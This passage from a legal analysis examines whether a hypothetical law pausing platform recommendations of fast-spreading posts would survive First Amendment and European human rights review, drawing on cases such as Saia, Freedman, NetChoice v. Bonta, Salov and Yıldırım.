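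Courts' hostility to prior restraints extends to amplifiers. In Saia v. New York, a year before Kovacs, the Supreme Court struck down a rule in Lockport, New York, that let people use loudspeakers outdoors only with the police chief's permission. The Court held that the rule was a prior restraint because nothing guided or limited the chief's decision. The hypothetical statute's trigger resembles Trenton's noise rule, but a review by officials would resemble Lockport's permits.

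Handing the review to the platform solves only part of the problem. If the state writes the standard and fines platforms for releasing the wrong posts, platforms will protect themselves by holding too many. Keller traces the legal objection to Smith v. California (1959), in which the Court refused to let a state punish booksellers for obscene books they didn't know about, because fear of punishment would have led them to stop selling lawful books too. A federal appeals court later objected to a rule that made cable operators "both judge and jury" over other people's programmes. Platforms would have the same reason to hold too many posts if they lost legal immunity for any post that passed the threshold, a possibility Keller also discusses.

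The platform could instead review posts under its own rules, with no penalty for releasing one. This is the legally safest kind of review because the state would take no position on the content. But a platform could satisfy the statute by glancing at each post and approving it, or it could leave posts unreviewed for weeks. The statute would need a deadline to prevent such delays.

The author of a post could challenge the hold as a prior restraint. The government could respond that the author has already published the post and can go on publishing. The author could answer that every recommendation to a new reader is a future communication, which the law forbids until someone gives permission. The author's argument is stronger when the hold lasts until approval. A fixed one-hour pause needs no permission, so a court could more easily treat it as a rule about timing.

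Two precedents show what safeguards a hold with official review would need. Under Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censor had to go to court promptly, bear the burden of proof and stop a film only briefly in the meantime. Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002) requires less of content-neutral permit systems, which need clear standards and effective court review. The hypothetical statute would fail both tests because it has neither a standard nor a deadline.

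### Do platforms speak through their feeds?

Platforms would bring their own free speech claim, separate from their users'. Keller argues that a circuit breaker law would stop a platform from telling people "I predict you'll like this", at least about some posts. If the law covered only fast-spreading posts, it would especially limit what platforms could say about breaking news. Courts are now considering whether such a prediction counts as speech, because Moody did not decide the question for feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

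California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents. Meta (2025) challenged the law, arguing that choosing and ordering posts for a feed is an "expressive choice" like compiling a newspaper's opinion page. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) rejected this argument in August, along with similar ones from TikTok and YouTube. Judge Edward Davila reasoned that personalised feeds are "a mirror" of users' apparent interests. People at a company that bans hate speech have judged it to be bad, but a feed full of cat videos doesn't mean anyone there thinks cats are good.

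*A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (Calvert, 2026) said the order harmed platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. Platforms can also argue that newspaper editors keep their rights even though they print what they expect readers to like. Davila answers that the platforms' software chooses posts without regard to what they mean. That is a real difference, though it seems odd that a company would have weaker rights because it gives less attention to what it recommends.

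If this reasoning holds, much of the hypothetical statute would not restrict platform speech. But the statute also covers posts that staff deliberately promote. If Facebook's staff chose to recommend a health agency's warning, that choice would be expressive even by Davila's standard, and the law would block that recommendation once the warning became popular enough. Legislators could exempt posts chosen by staff, but the company could then exempt any post it favours from the limit.

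Davila also rejected the claim that SB 976 violates users' right to receive information, since minors can still search for anything they want. This supports the hypothetical statute, which doesn't restrict search. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) describes a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups take the opposite view, arguing that the law prevents young people from relying on tools that help speech reach them. Search is a poor substitute for those tools when a user doesn't know that a post exists.

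The order is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could change the result. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that he also refused to suspend the feed rules during the appeal. In September the companies asked the appeals court to block the rules, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

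### Other rulings on feeds and friction

The Ninth Circuit's earlier decision about the same California law, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), is more useful on friction. The court considered two default settings for minors' accounts. One hid the number of likes and shares on each post. The court found this content-based because it suppressed particular information, and held that it probably failed strict scrutiny. *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025), from EPIC, a privacy group that supported the law, lists voluntary filters as the less restrictive option. The court left the other setting in force, which limited contact with users outside a minor's connections regardless of the message.

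In this case, the requirement to hide a share counter was the part that failed, although it might seem gentler than limiting who can see a post. A state that wanted to slow rapid sharing by hiding the counter would face this ruling. Requiring a notice that nobody has checked a post would raise a different difficulty, because it would force the platform to deliver a message.

Other appeals courts have recently been willing to uphold limits on minors' use of social media. The Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio in June 2026, according to Masnick and Gellis, whose hostile commentary accuses the court of accepting a moral panic. MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026) reports that the Eleventh Circuit found Florida's restrictions probably constitutional in October. That court remarked that the law was as likely to affect Truth Social, Trump's platform,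 as Instagram, which bears on whether the law takes political sides.

These rulings help the hypothetical statute less than they seem to. They concern children, whom states have more freedom to protect, while the statute would limit what adults see. None of them concerns a threshold based on a post's popularity.

A numerical threshold has the advantage of being clearer than some newer laws. MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) describes a challenge to an Arkansas law against algorithms or design features that could "cause" harms such as eating disorders or addiction. A platform can't easily know in advance whether it has broken that rule, but it can tell when a count reaches 100,000.

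### The human rights test

Courts outside the United States would apply different tests. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights both protect freedom of expression, including the right to receive information. Both allow restrictions that have a clear basis in law, serve an aim listed in the treaty and are necessary and proportionate. The United States has ratified the Covenant but declared that people can't enforce it directly in American courts.

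When a state orders a platform to pause recommendations of a post, it interferes with speech that would otherwise have reached people. A government could argue that nobody has a right to a recommendation, so pausing one takes nothing away. That argument works for a platform defending its own decision, but it is much weaker when the state orders the pause. The European Court of Human Rights has treated delay as serious in itself. In Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom (1991), a case about newspaper reports on a former spy's memoirs, it called news "a perishable commodity" that could lose all its value after even a short delay.

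The Court has taken a similar approach to blocking. In Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey (2012), Turkey had blocked all of Google Sites because of one page, which cut off an unrelated academic website. The Court found a violation even though the block's effects were limited. But a limited effect is not always enough to bring a claim. In Akdeniz v. Turkey (2014), the Court turned away a user who had lost access to two music sites, partly because music was easy to find elsewhere. In Cengiz and Others v. Turkey (2015), it let regular YouTube users challenge a block on that site, which had no real equivalent.

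An author whose post the state had held would have a stronger claim than a reader who missed it. A short automatic pause would probably count as a restriction on speech, but a mild one, which the state could justify more easily than a severe one. The chance to appeal helps justify the pause but doesn't stop it from being a restriction.

**Legality** requires that a law limit official discretion and be clear enough for people to foresee its effects. A public threshold of 100,000 interactions meets this requirement far better than an undefined review. In Yıldırım, the Court said that a measure stopping publication in advance needs tight legal limits and effective court review.

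**Legitimate aim.** Both treaties list public health, public order and the rights of others as legitimate aims, but neither lists truth. Salov v. Ukraine (2005) concerned a lawyer convicted after passing on copies of a forged newspaper that falsely reported the president's death shortly before an election. The European Court held that Article 10 doesn't forbid spreading information merely because people strongly suspect it is untrue, and found the conviction unjustified. A state would therefore have to name the harm it feared, such as poisoning from a fake cure.

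Reach matters when judging whether a restriction is necessary and proportionate. Salov won partly because he had only eight copies, so a state could fairly argue that a post with 100,000 interactions poses a greater danger. European law also accepts that reach can be restricted separately from publication. Keller's example is the EU's "right to be forgotten", under which a search engine may have to stop listing a page for some searches although the page itself stays lawful and online.

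The problem is that the statute would hold every popular post to catch a few dangerous ones. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, says in General Comment No. 34 that restrictions must use the least intrusive means that can achieve their aim, and that restrictions on websites and similar systems should generally be "content-specific". American doctrine generally favours restrictions that do not depend on content. Limiting the brake to posts that make dangerous medical claims would therefore probably make the statute harder to defend in the US Supreme Court but easier to defend in the European Court of Human Rights, provided that the definition was precise.

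A narrow limit can still fail legal review if it lasts too long. In Ürper and Others v. Turkey (2009), Turkish courts had suspended whole newspapers for periods of 15 days to a month. The European Court found a violation and suggested that Turkey could have acted against particular issues or articles instead. A hold on one post is much narrower. But in the earlier example of a post with a 12-hour half-life, a 24-hour hold reduced the audience by about 63% and a one-hour hold by only 5%, so a state would struggle to call the longer hold a minor delay.

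Platforms can rely on Article 10 too. In Google LLC and Others v. Russia (2025), the European Court ruled against heavy penalties on Google for not removing YouTube videos and not restoring a television channel's account. A very large fine for releasing a post too early could raise the same problem. The EU and British rules on crises reduce this risk because they largely let platforms choose which measures to take.

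### The design features that matter most

In the United States, the statute's legality depends mainly on whether the state uses anything besides a number to choose which posts to hold back. Under the human rights treaties, it depends more on how long a harmless post is delayed and whether an independent court can correct mistakes. The table gives the likely effect of each design choice.

| Design choice | First Amendment | Articles 19 and 10 |
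|---|---|---|
| Trigger based only on a number | Helps greatly, if the law's purpose is also neutral | Clear, but catches many harmless posts |
| Trigger limited to dangerous false claims | Probably brings strict scrutiny | Can help, if the law defines the danger precisely |
| Official approval before release | Probably a prior restraint | Needs tight limits and prompt court review |
| Platform review under its own rules, with no penalty for release | Safest form of review | Helps, but the state still answers for the hold |
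| Automatic release after a short, fixed time | Helps with tailoring and prior restraint | Helps greatly with proportionality |
| Limit on recommendations only | Leaves other ways to communicate | Makes the restriction milder |
| Hidden share counter | Probably content-based under the Ninth Circuit's ruling | Judged by its effect and purpose |

A legislature that wanted one law to survive in both American and European courts could require platforms to stop recommending a post for one hour once it reaches a published threshold, with recommendations resuming automatically afterward. The platform could check the post during that hour but would not have to. An American court could still find too little evidence that the pause prevents harm, and a European court could still question why it applies to harmless posts such as football clips. Even so, this version has a much better chance than the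 statute as written, mainly because no post would need anyone's approval to spread again.
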